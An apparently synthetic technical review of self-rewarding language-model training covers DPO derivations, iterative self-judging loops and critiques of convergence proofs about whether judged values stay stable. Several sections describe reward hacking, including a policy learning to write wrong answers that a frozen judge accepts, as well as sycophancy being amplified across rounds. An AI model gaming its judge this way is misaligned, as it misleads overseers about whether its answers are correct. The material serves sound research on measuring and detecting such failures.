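# Self-Rewarding and Self-Judging Language Model Training: Do the Judged Values Stay Stable?

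## How a model is trained on its own judgements, and what counts as a stable value

In self-rewarding training, a language model, or an earlier version of it, scores the answers from which its next version learns. This is a form of post-training, which takes place after a model has learned to predict text and before it reaches users. Developers usually begin post-training with example answers, then use comparisons in which people say which of two answers they prefer. These comparisons are expensive to collect, and a scoring model that learns from them has the same limits. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) argued that a model meant to exceed human ability would also need better-than-human feedback, and proposed that the model provide it.

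Repeating the procedure creates a self-judging loop. In each round the model writes answers, judges them and trains on the result, and the trained model starts the next round. The judge's preferences therefore shape later answers and, if the same weights do both jobs, may shape later judgements too. Over many rounds a sound standard might last or even improve, but a small flaw might grow, so the loop tests whether values stay stable. A "value" here is a measurable tendency in what a model writes or in which answers it scores highly, such as a readiness to flatter or a preference for risk. The tests work the same way whether or not a model holds values as a person does.

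### Policy, judge and loss

The model has two roles in the loop. As the policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, it assigns a probability to every possible answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ and samples its answer from those probabilities. As the judge, it takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. In the simplest loops, both roles use the same weights and differ only in their instructions.

Scores turn into training data as preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, a winning answer $y_w$ and a losing answer $y_l$. The older way to learn from pairs has two steps. Developers first fit a reward model, which gives any answer a number $r(x,y)$, and then use reinforcement learning to find the policy that maximizes

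$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The second term is a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the model at the start of training. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved. It is the average, over answers drawn from the new policy, of $\log \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$. It equals zero when the two models agree exactly and grows as the new policy puts more probability on answers that were unlikely under the reference model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy among the kinds of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from narrowing to a handful of high-scoring answers. Both reasons matter more when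 training runs in a loop, because the policy can drift in every round.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of the same paper, gets rid of the separate reward model. The penalized objective has an exact solution,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Rafailov and colleagues solve this equation for $r$ and put the result into the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula in which the chance that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards. $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels, and what remains is a loss that mentions nothing except the two models and the pairs:

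$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with weights $\theta$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first logarithm measures how much more probable the winner has become since the start of the round, and the second does the same for the loser. At the start both are zero, so $\sigma(0)$ is one half and the loss on each pair is about 0.693. If $\beta$ is 0.1, and training multiplies the winner's probability by $e$ (about 2.7) and divides the loser's by the same factor, the bracket becomes 0.2 and the loss falls to about 0.598. Each update gives more weight to pairs the model still orders wrongly than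 to pairs it already orders correctly.

The KL penalty now enters the formula through the reference model instead of as a separate term, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes. The choice of reference therefore determines which model the penalty keeps the trained model close to. In iterative DPO, the model from one round typically becomes the reference for the next, according to *TPMM-DPO* (2026), so a bias that noisy preferences introduce into one model becomes part of the next model's starting point.

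If the rewards never change and each round reaches the exact solution above, every round multiplies the odds by another factor of $\exp(r/\beta)$. Three rounds give $\exp(3r/\beta)$, the same as one round with a penalty a third as strong, so the model is tied less closely to the original. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) compared a fixed reference with an updated one on mathematics problems. The updated reference produced a much better final model but also made the variety of solutions fall quickly.

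### One round, step by step

Yuan and colleagues started from Llama 2 70B, an openly released model from Meta, which they call $M_0$. They fine-tuned it on two small sets of seed data to get $M_1$. The first set held 3,200 prompts and answers that people had written for the Open Assistant dataset. The second held 1,630 examples of judging, each with a short justification and a score out of 5. An early version of the model wrote those justifications and scores, and the team kept only the ones that ranked the answers as human annotators had.

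1. A separate model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes a new prompt after seeing eight examples of prompts.
2. The current model samples four answers.
3. The same model judges each answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5. Its scores vary from one sampling to the next, so the procedure averages the three.
4. The answer with the highest average becomes the winner and the one with the lowest becomes the loser. If these two averages are equal, the prompt drops out.
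5. DPO, with $\beta$ at 0.1, trains the current model on all the pairs.
6. The resulting model writes and judges the answers of the next round.

The judgements of $M_1$ yielded 3,964 pairs for training $M_2$, and those of $M_2$ yielded 6,942 for training $M_3$. Yuan and colleagues count three iterations, but the first is the seed training, so the model was trained on its own judgements in only two of them.

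In this invented example, the prompt is a question about how to tell a friend that his business plan is weak, and the model's four answers receive the scores below.

| Answer | Three judgements | Average | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: some praise, one criticism | 4, 3, 4 | 3.67 | none |
| B: long and warm, criticism near the end | 5, 4, 5 | 4.67 | winner |
| C: three blunt sentences | 3, 2, 3 | 2.67 | loser |
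| D: questions to put to the friend | 4, 5, 4 | 4.33 | none |

DPO uses only the fact that B beat C, so their two-point gap counts no more than the gap between 3.67 and 3.33 would. B is also longer, kinder and less direct than C, and the update raises the probability of B as a whole. Over thousands of pairs, the accidental differences should mostly cancel out, while the effect of any feature that the judge consistently scores a little higher accumulates. A slight preference for warmth over candour in the judge's scores could therefore make the model's responses consistently favour warmth, without any single judgement looking wrong.

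Ties can reduce the number of usable training pairs. When Yuan and colleagues trained a model without the judging examples, it often broke the scoring format, and when it followed the format, its scores clustered at 4. The first round therefore produced 541 usable pairs instead of 3,964.

Much of this loop was outside the model's control. People wrote the seed answers, and human rankings filtered the seed judgements. The judging prompt, which stayed the same throughout, awards one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, with no separate point for truth or for avoiding harm. The model trained only on the seed answers ranked pairs of answers as people had in 65.1% of cases with this prompt, but in only 26.6% with another five-point prompt. A fixed model wrote the new training prompts, although the trained models could write them too. Claude 2, an Anthropic model,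 played a small part as an outside judge by comparing successive checkpoints on 253 validation prompts to decide when training should stop. Yuan and colleagues reported that helpfulness rose over the two rounds. They ran no safety evaluation and left open whether their loop could lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score is meant to measure.

### Who judges, with what score, and how the weights change

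In Yuan and colleagues' loop, the judge changes along with the policy. A developer can instead use a frozen earlier version of the model, or a different model, as the judge. Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training on AI feedback guided by written principles, uses a model's preferences to train a separate reward model, which then stays fixed. A fixed judge's standard cannot change, but the policy does change and may come to write answers unlike any on which the judge was reliable. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, treats this problem as a main trigger of hacking. The usual remedy is to update the judge, though the survey warns that the judge and policy may then converge on a new form of hacking that is harder to detect.

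Some developers check the judge as it changes. *J-Zero* (2026) trains a question-writer, a solver and a judge together, and tests the judge from every round on RM-Bench, an outside benchmark for reward models. Average accuracy rose from 92.61 to 93.95, while accuracy on the safety questions started at 98.69 and barely changed. This is decent evidence that the judge stayed competent, but weaker evidence about whether its preferences shifted in matters the benchmark does not cover.

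The score itself can take several forms. A written verdict, as in the table above, applies to any kind of answer. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, leave such verdicts aside and sort the alternatives that need no label from outside. One rests on agreement: the model answers the same question many times, and each answer that matches the commonest result earns a reward of 1. If five samples out of eight end in 42, those five earn the reward whether or not 42 is right. Another uses the model's own probability, for example the average

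$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_t$ is the $t$-th token (a word or part of a word) and $|y|$ is the number of tokens. An answer scores well if the model found each next token easy to predict. Voting needs answers that a program can compare, which suits sums and rules out most advice, so tests of values in open-ended writing have mainly the verdict to work with. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, rank the available signals by reliability, with proof checkers first, then program tests, then learned judges, and a model's own confidence or consistency last. They find that the strength of reported self-improvement follows that order, and they call this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law.

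The remaining choice is how a score changes the weights. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, show that the common methods all adjust the probability of each token and differ in the coefficient they apply. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers gives every token a coefficient of 1. Filtered fine-tuning gives 1 to answers that pass a check and 0 to the rest. Reinforcement learning uses the reward minus the penalty, so the coefficient can be negative and make an answer less likely. DPO likewise makes the losing answer less likely, while making the winner more likely. The choice of method can determine whether a loop improves the model at all. When Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned on 11,254 answers with perfect scores and used no losing answers, the model won 29% of comparisons with the baseline and lost about as many. Bhatia, Nayak and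 Kamath (2025), in *Value Drifts*, also found that different preference algorithms produced different values from the same preference data. A finding about one kind of loop may therefore not hold for another, even with the same judge.

### Four things that can happen to a value

Measuring change takes a number for the value before the loop begins and the same number after each round. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, offer a clear definition. They instil a trait in a model, score its strength from 1 to 100, and subtract the starting score from the score after each cycle $j$:

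$$\Delta_j = s(M_j) - s(M_{\mathrm{seed}}).$$

The study counts a trait as amplified if the difference reaches 15 points in the fourth cycle or later, a threshold set above the noise in its scoring. Smaller changes count as maintenance, and a clear fall counts as decay.

That takes care of direction, but a test of a self-judging loop has to separate four outcomes.

| Outcome | The loop's own score | The value on an outside yardstick | Variety of answers |
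|---|---|---|---|
| The value holds | level or rising | within noise of the start | roughly kept |
| The value drifts | level or rising | moves away from the start | often kept |
| The policy exploits the judge | rising | the quality behind the score stalls or falls | often kept |
| Variety collapses | can stay high | hard to interpret | nearly gone |

Drift and exploitation are easy to confuse because either can cause a judge instructed to reward correct answers to accept more wrong ones over time. In drift, the judge's standard has become more lenient, whereas in exploitation the standard is unchanged and the policy has learned to write errors that the judge accepts. Freezing the original judge and having it grade the later answers separates the two. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, did this with Qwen3-4B, a small model trained on its own judgements of its answers to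 school mathematics problems. The original judge accepted 65% of the wrong answers written before training and 89% of those written afterwards. Because the judge was frozen, the increase must have come from a change in the answers.

Collapse must be measured separately because a collapsed model can appear to hold a value strongly. In one run, Roe and colleagues seeded a model with superstitious optimism. By the last cycles it scored near the maximum for that trait, but its responses consisted mostly of repeated lucky emojis. Some measures of fluency miss this kind of collapse. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, is low for long repetitive passages because repetition is easy to predict, so Roe and colleagues had to add a version calculated only on short blocks.

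### Why the loop's own score settles nothing

Training pushes the judge's score up. A rising score mostly shows that the training worked as an optimizer, and all four outcomes are compatible with it. Zhou's experiment makes the point with simple algebra. Let $a$ be the share of answers that are correct, $t$ the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The pass rate, the only one of these quantities visible from inside the loop, is

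$$p = a\,t + (1-a)\,f.$$

Before training, the judge accepted about 96% of correct answers ($t$) and 65% of wrong ones ($f$), and the pass rate was 0.716. After two rounds the pass rate was 0.938, but accuracy had gone from 20.9% to 20.2%, measured against an answer key that Zhou kept out of both the judging and the training. If $t$ and $f had not changed, a pass rate of 0.938 would have required accuracy of about 92%. The whole rise came from $f$, because the judge accepted a larger share of wrong answers.

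The effect was large partly because Zhou made the models answer without written reasoning, to keep their accuracy low and leave plenty of errors to exploit. With reasoning allowed, the gap between pass rate and accuracy shrank from 0.735 to roughly 0.1. The formula is ambiguous either way, however, and the ambiguity is worse for values than for sums because no answer key exists to supply $a$. When the writer and judge share weights, both can also change together, and the score then stays high at every step.

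Even a good outside measurement of stability can't show whether a value is a good one, because it only compares a model with its own past. If a model flattered people before the first round and its judge rewards flattery, it may flatter just as much ten rounds later, and a test would correctly find no drift. Chen and colleagues use the term "frame lock-in" for the general case, in which a loop is honest, varied and stable but still optimizes for an objective that was never right, or no longer is. They point out that other failures show up in quantities the loop already tracks, while this one can be detected only by criteria from outside the loop. A finding that a value stayed stable is therefore good news only if there was independent reason to approve of the value in the first place.

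### What a test needs

Testing whether a value is stable first requires measuring it before the loop starts, on prompts the loop never trains on. For example, *value dynamics*, a project posted on the forum LessWrong, fine-tuned small models to favour risky gambles, let a judge select which of their answers they trained on next, and counted after every round how often they chose the gamble on held-out prompts. Counting choices doesn't require a second model to interpret them, but most traits are harder to measure. Roe and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to score answers to twelve questions per trait, and they acknowledge that a stronger judge and more questions would have been better.

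The second requirement is therefore a measure outside the training loop. Using a different model as the judge only partly meets it. When Zhou showed the trained model's wrong answers to judges from two other families, Llama and Gemma, both accepted a larger share after training than before, with Gemma's rising from 76% to 92%. Even when Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all had to agree, 55% of the wrong answers passed. Human labels, known answers or program execution are safer, because the loop cannot alter them and they do not share a language model's tendency to favour plausible text.

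A test also needs more rounds than most have had, because a change that levels off and one that continues may look alike after two rounds. In *value dynamics*, selection had most of its effect in the first rounds and then levelled off. In the DPO loops of Roe and colleagues that kept building on the previous model, some traits kept rising until they reached their maximum.

Finally, researchers have to repeat the whole training process with several random seeds, the arbitrary numbers that determine which answers the model samples and the order in which it trains on them. Roe and colleagues took cases in which plain fine-tuning on a model's own outputs had amplified a trait, and repeated each ten times from the same starting model, changing only the seed. Sycophancy was amplified again in five of the ten runs, and superstition in none. In one set of runs in *value dynamics* that differed only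 by seed, the value rose in some runs and fell in others. Depending on the seed, a single run from either project could have supported a confident claim that the loop strengthens a value or that it does not.

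## What the mathematics of self-reward proves

Most training runs stop after a few rounds, too early to show where a loop would settle. Proofs can cover any number of rounds, but only for loops simple enough to write as an equation. They rely on two ideas. A *fixed point* is a state that an update leaves unchanged. If a model flatters in 30% of its answers both before and after a round, then 30% is a fixed point. A *contraction* is an update that moves any two starting states closer together, by at least a set proportion each time. For example, "halve the number and add 10" is a contraction. Starting from 100, it gives 60, 40 and 30. Starting from 0, it gives 10, 15 and 17.5. Both sequences approach 20. A contraction has only one fixed point, and the starting state matters less after each update.

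If self-judging acted as a contraction on values, a badly trained model and a well trained one would end up with the same values. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang et al., 2026) makes a similar-sounding claim, that repeated self-reward overcomes a poor start. He et al., who studied rewards that need no outside label, concluded nearly the opposite, that such rewards amplify whatever the model already preferred. The two results are compatible because the contraction applies to the model's confidence and the amplification to its choice of answer.

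### Sharpening by majority vote

He and colleagues analyse the majority-vote reward, which is 1 for an answer that matches the commonest result and 0 for any other. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives the favoured answer. In a full step, training reaches the exact solution of the penalized objective, with the current model as the reference. Favoured answers therefore gain a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, the rest keep a factor of 1, and after rescaling the new share is

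$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}.$$

Dividing by $1-p'$ gives a simpler form:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Each full step multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by the same number, whether or not that answer is right.

The same arithmetic applies to a trait if the judge always favors the model's more common behavior. This is an idealization, because He and colleagues write about answers that a program can compare. With $\beta$ at 1, each step multiplies the odds of the more common behavior by about 2.7. The table follows two models, one that initially shows the trait in 60% of its answers and one that initially shows it in 40%.

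| Full steps | Model starting at 60% | Model starting at 40% | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 20 |
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 61 |
| 2 | 92% | 8% | 83 |
| 3 | 97% | 3% | 94 |

The gap grows, so this update is not a contraction. Its stable fixed points are 0% and 100%. A model that starts above 50% ends at 100%, and one that starts below 50% ends at 0%. A smaller $\beta$ makes this happen faster. At $\beta = 0.1$, one full step multiplies the odds by about 22,000.

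The trait moves all the way to 100% only because the reference changes every round. If the original model stayed the reference, the exact solution would be the same each time, and the trait, which began at 60%, would stop at 80%.

He and colleagues state the long-run result as their Theorem 1. The favoured answer's probability converges to 1 geometrically, meaning that the remaining distance shrinks by a roughly constant factor each round, and they give the factor as $e^{-1/\beta}$. In the limit the model never gives another answer, though the different ways of reasoning towards the favoured answer keep the relative frequencies they had at the start. The theorem makes two assumptions:

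- the majority answer stays the same in every round;
- the majority answer's share rises in every round.

A share that rises every round need not reach 100%, however. The sequence 60%, 70%, 75%, 77.5%, in which each rise is half the previous one, goes up for ever and never passes 80%. It also never overshoots the full step, so it meets every condition in the main text. The appendix fills the gap with a stronger assumption, that each round covers at least a fixed fraction $\eta$ of the distance to the full step. The share then does converge to 1, but at a speed that depends on $\eta$. If every round covers exactly that fraction, then close to the limit each round multiplies the remaining distance by

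$$1 - \eta\,(1 - e^{-1/\beta}).$$

With $\beta$ at 1, full steps leave 37% of the distance each round, while steps a tenth as large leave about 94%. Even with full steps, the stated rate holds only in the limit. In the example that starts at 60%, successive rounds multiply the distance to 100% by 0.49, 0.42 and 0.39, approaching 0.37. The theorem is more useful for predicting the direction of change than its speed, especially because the default training settings of He and colleagues include no KL penalty and therefore no $\beta$ to put into the formula.

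The assumption of a stable majority held when they checked it by training on four problems separately, with 1,024 samples per round. The most common answer started with between 7% and 15% of the samples, never lost its lead, and had over 98% after 50 steps. The assumption is less safe with eight samples, their usual setting. If a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, the less common answer wins outright in about 17% of eight-sample votes and ties in another 23%. With large steps, one early win can make the minority answer the model's most common one, so the outcome depends partly on luck.

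He and colleagues conclude that every internal reward of this kind sharpens the model's initial preferences. For rewards other than majority voting, they offer a proof sketch and acknowledge that a rigorous proof needs further conditions. The sketch works only if a more probable answer always earns a higher reward, which isn't true of rewards that average over tokens. For example, a two-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.5 is more probable overall than a ten-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.8 (0.25 against 0.11), but the longer answer has the higher average and so earns the higher reward. Such a reward can favour long, predictable text over the answer the model would give most often, which fits the repetition that He and colleagues saw in some runs.

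Under majority voting, a unanimous vote is a fixed point of training whether or not the answer is correct. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "0" to every mathematics problem. All its samples agree, so they all earn the full reward, and because none scores higher than another, training has nothing to reinforce. The paper's method, CoVo, also takes the reasoning into account. At each step of a solution, it checks which of the sampled final answers is most probable under the model, and it rewards solutions whose steps favor their own final answer early and consistently.

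This comparison needs several different answers. If every sample ends in "0", every step points to "0" because there is no alternative, and the consistency score is perfect. Zhang and colleagues recognise that variety may fall during training, and add a bonus for less predictable steps. The bonus reduces the advantage of always answering "0", but it also comes from the model's own probabilities, so CoVo still has no reference outside the model.

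### A proof that confidence grows

Fu and colleagues wanted to explain why self-rewarding loops improve at all, when training on a model's own output might be expected to degrade it. Their reward is the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives to an answer:

$$r_t(y \mid x) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x).$$

In each round the model draws $n$ pairs of answers, and a regression in the style of DPO fits the next model to the differences in reward. With unlimited data, a full step would give

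$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta$ at 1, this update squares every probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. If a model gives two answers probabilities of 60% and 40%, they become 69% and 31% after one round, 84% and 16% after two, and 96% and 4% after three. The ranking of the answers by probability never changes.

Fu and colleagues measure progress by the *policy condition number*,

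$$\kappa_t = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x) \mid x)}\right],$$

where $y_t^*(x)$ is the answer that the model finds most probable for prompt $x$. A model that always gives the same answer to a prompt has a condition number of 1. If the top answer to every prompt has a probability of 1%, the condition number is 100. Long answers make it enormous, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

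Theorem 4.1 is about a single round. For any algorithm that learns from $n$ samples, Fu and colleagues describe a hard case in which the failure rate is at least of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0 \log|\Pi|}{n}},$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate models. Failure means that the trained model gives its own top answer a probability of one half or less. The threshold has a practical meaning. Suppose 55% of a model's answers begin with A and then split evenly among ten continuations, while 45% begin with B and all continue the same way. The most probable complete answer begins with B, but a model that picks the likeliest token at each step will begin with A and miss it. Above one half this can't happen.

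The hard case consists mostly of prompts that reveal nothing, plus a few on which many answers are almost equally probable and one is slightly ahead. With too few samples, no algorithm can tell which answer is the model's favourite, but it can still put high probability on one answer. A program that ignored the samples and put all its probability on an arbitrary answer would have a failure rate of zero, which contradicts the theorem as worded. The proof instead defines success as giving more than half the probability to the *starting* model's favourite, and the argument supports a bound on success in that sense.

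Theorem 5.3 extends the analysis to $T$ rounds and needs two more quantities. The minimum confidence $c$ is the lowest probability that the top answer has on any prompt in any round, from round 0 to round $T$. The margin $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top answer and the runner-up. Fu and colleagues assume that the ideal next model is among the candidates and that $\beta$ is at most of the order of $1/\sqrt{n}$. Let $F_T$ be the share of prompts on which the final model gives its own top answer a probability of $1-\delta$ or less. Then, with high probability,

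$$F_T \lesssim \frac{c^{-1/2}}{\gamma\,\delta\,n^{1/2}}\,\Big(1 + \sqrt{c\,\kappa_0}\; s^{-(T-1)}\Big), \qquad s = \sqrt{1+\sqrt{nc}}.$$

The symbol $\lesssim$ hides constants and logarithms. On the right-hand side, the starting model appears explicitly only through $\kappa_0$, in a term that shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues use this to explain why self-rewarding works. In their account, early rounds stabilize the model, and the result then depends on how much data each round has. They also call this a safeguard that keeps a flawed model from amplifying its biases.

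### How much the fading term is worth

The term that fades is at most 1 even after one round. Since $c$ is a minimum over every round, including round 0, the starting model gives its top answer a probability of at least $c$ on every prompt, so $\kappa_0 \le 1/c$ and $\sqrt{c\,\kappa_0} \le 1$. The bracket is therefore at most $1 + 1 = 2$ after one round and falls to 1 in the limit of infinitely many rounds. Iteration improves the stated bound by at most a factor of two, however poor the starting model is.

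A corollary in the same paper has the same problem. It gives the number of rounds needed to make the effect of the start negligible as

$$T \gtrsim \frac{\log(c\kappa_0)}{\log(1+\sqrt{nc})}.$$

Since $c\kappa_0$ can't exceed 1, its logarithm is zero or negative, and the loop meets the requirement before it begins.

The appendix in the 4 February 2026 version doesn't fix this. Its contraction argument has the condition number falling towards a fixed point $U$. But $U$ is larger than $1 + 1/c$, and the initial value $\kappa_0$ is at most $1/c$, so the sequence starts below $U$ and the bound rises towards it. The lemma behind the argument also assumes that every possible answer has a probability of at least $c$, though the step that uses this assumption needs it only for the top answer.

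The proof contains a stronger result than the published bound. Let $A$ be the error bound for a single round, which shrinks as $n$ grows and $\beta$ falls. An intermediate line shows that $\kappa_1$ is at most $1 + A/c$, plus a term that also vanishes with $A$. So with enough data, one round brings the condition number close to 1 from any start that meets the assumptions. Fu and colleagues then replace this line with a looser one containing $1 + 1/c$, which loses this guarantee. Their method may yield a real contraction theorem for confidence, but the published bound doesn't provide one.

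The bound is informative only when it is below 1, which requires more data per round than most loops have. Suppose an answer is 100 tokens long and the most likely token never has a probability above 0.9. The top answer then has a probability of at most $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.00003, and $c$ is no larger. With $\gamma$ at 0.1 and $\delta$ at 0.5, the bound falls below 1 only when $n$ exceeds about 15 million pairs per round, even ignoring the hidden constants and logarithms. Yuan and colleagues, whose loop the theorem is supposed to explain, used fewer than 7,000 pairs in each round.

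The theorem's range for $\beta$ raises another doubt about why the rounds matter. If $n$ is 10,000 and $\beta$ is 0.01, the exponent in the full step is 101, so a single exact step turns a 60 to 40 split into odds of more than $10^{17}$ to 1. A loop with these settings would need more rounds only because a finite sample gives an imperfect estimate of that step.

### Confidence in which answer?

Even a repaired theorem would not settle whether the judged values stay stable, because Fu and colleagues use the model's log-probability for an answer as the reward, while the loop of Yuan and colleagues uses written verdicts. A model acting as judge can give a high score to an answer it would rarely write, so its verdicts might correct its habits. A log-probability reward can't do this, because it is higher for answers the model is already more likely to write. Written verdicts also vary between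 samples, whereas the reward in the proof is exact. Fu and colleagues point out that performance in published experiments rises quickly and then levels off, as expected from an exponentially fading term. Many other processes produce the same curve, so this is weak evidence that the theory describes loops with written verdicts.

Under the theorem, a model also succeeds by becoming more confident, whichever answer it favors. For example, suppose two models are asked whether to make a risky investment. One recommends it in 60% of its answers and the other advises against it in 60%, so both have a condition number of 1.67. After three full steps with $\beta$ at 1, one recommends the investment 96% of the time and the other 4%. Both condition numbers have fallen to 1.04, so both models have converged by the measure of Fu and colleagues, even though their advice differs more than it did at the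 start.

Their own inequality for one round leads to the same conclusion. It limits how often the new model gives too little probability to the *previous* model's most probable answer. If the new model gives that answer more than half the probability, it is still the most probable. So on most prompts, a loop that meets the conditions keeps the answer it began with and raises its probability, whether that answer is honest or flattering. Fu and colleagues acknowledge in passing that the early rounds are "not aimed at fitting an external true preference", which is hard to reconcile with their description of the effect as self-correction of bias.

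Their use of the word "collapse" is also confusing. They write that a growing condition number would mean a model is becoming narrow and overconfident, but by their definition the number grows when the model becomes less confident. Its ideal value is 1, which describes a model with a single answer to each prompt, a state that researchers who measure variety would call collapse.

Fu and colleagues also prove a version of the theorem for linear softmax models, in which the trained weights enter the log-probabilities linearly apart from the rescaling. This version has the same two terms in the bracket and so the same factor of two. They say that extending the theorem to full transformers, the networks behind current language models, is an open problem.

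### When the preference comes from outside

The mathematics changes when the selector doesn't depend on the model. In curated retraining, a generative model produces samples, people choose some of them, and the next model trains on the chosen ones. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) states its main claim in its title, where "self-consuming" means trained on their own output.

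A case with two kinds of answer shows how this can happen. Suppose people choose one answer from each pair, and when only one of the two has a certain trait, they choose that one 60% of the time. If a share $p$ of the model's answers has the trait, a fraction $p^2$ of the pairs contains it twice and a fraction $2p(1-p)$ contains it once. The share among the chosen answers is

$$p' = p^2 + 0.6 \cdot 2p(1-p) = p + 0.2\,p(1-p).$$

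The added term is positive for any share between 0 and 1, so the trait spreads from any nonzero starting share. The starting share affects how long this takes, but the people choosing determine the outcome. A trait that starts at 10% passes 90% after 22 rounds, whereas under majority voting it would have died out.

A frozen judge can take the place of the people, as long as its preference stays the same on the new answers that the model learns to write. The loop then converges on what the judge prefers, whether or not that preference is sound. Even choosing one kind of answer only 60% of the time is enough to eliminate the other kind. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports a shift towards the preferred kind in an image model retrained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. Under honest curation, the model produced more and more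 aeroplanes, the class that the preference ranked highest. The study also let an adversary corrupt part of the selection. Adding real images moved the model's output back towards the real mixture of classes, but a limited number of them failed to protect the model. Outside data of this kind needs enough weight in training to offset the selection.

The example with pairs assumes one preference, and people disagree. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) takes up selection by people whose preferences differ, and *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) argues that plural preferences can keep variety alive. Whether they do may depend on how many answers each person chooses from. Suppose 60% of the people always take an answer with the trait if they see one, and 40% always take one without it. If each person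 chooses from $K$ answers, the next share is

$$p' = 0.6\,\big(1-(1-p)^K\big) + 0.4\,p^K.$$

With two answers to choose from, this is the same equation as before, and the trait goes to 100%. With three, its share settles at 80%. With a very large number, it settles at 60%, so each group's share of the output is proportional to its size. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* includes experiments that vary the number of answers, and a run on Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small language model, with one reward for helpfulness and another for safety.

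The same arithmetic applies to loops that use a panel of frozen judges. Averaging their scores creates a single preference, which tends to displace all others. Letting each judge select its own part of the training data can preserve several standards, provided each judge has enough answers to choose from.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment*, prove convergence for an existing training algorithm. SAIL, short for Self-Improving Alignment, deals with the shift in a model's outputs that training itself causes. The standard objective may not be strongly concave, which means that it may lack the shape of a single well-rounded hill, and an optimizer could then stall below the top. Wu and colleagues add a KL penalty and prove that the new objective $J$ satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition as long as the weights $\theta$ stay within a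 bounded region. In its standard form the condition is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\nabla J(\theta)\|^2 \;\ge\; \mu\,\big(J^* - J(\theta)\big),$$

where $J^*$ is the best achievable value and $\mu$ is a positive constant. The slope on the left can be close to zero only when the objective is close to its best value, so an optimizer that follows the slope can't stall on a lower plateau. This gives global convergence, and Wu and colleagues also report that their version beats the original on simulated control tasks and language model alignment tasks. The condition concerns the shape of the objective and leaves open whether the reward inside it is right. If that reward favours flattery, the best value of the objective belongs to a model that flatters, within the limits of the penalty.

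### What convergence means for a value

A value can converge without staying stable. A trait that goes from 60% to 97% and stays there has converged, but it has drifted 37 points from its starting level. A value holds from the first round only if the model starts at or very near a stable fixed point. Most ordinary dispositions don't start there, since a model asked the same question many times will often flatter the user in some answers and not in others.

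An average over prompts can hide this change. Suppose a model flatters in 60% of its answers to half the prompts and in 40% of its answers to the other half, for an average of 50%. After three full steps of majority voting with $\beta$ at 1, the rates are 97% and 3%, and the average is still 50%. A researcher who measured only the average would report that the value had stayed stable, although the model had become almost fully predictable on every prompt. If all the prompts had started at 60%, the average would have risen to 97%. The effect of sharpening on a measured value therefore depends on how the starting tendencies are spread over the prompts, and detecting it requires sampling each prompt repeatedly.

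The equations for sharpening also treat each prompt separately, but a language model uses the same weights for all of them. He et al. found that training on a few problems changed the answers to others. A value can spread in the same way from prompts in the loop to prompts outside it, and none of these theorems covers that spread.

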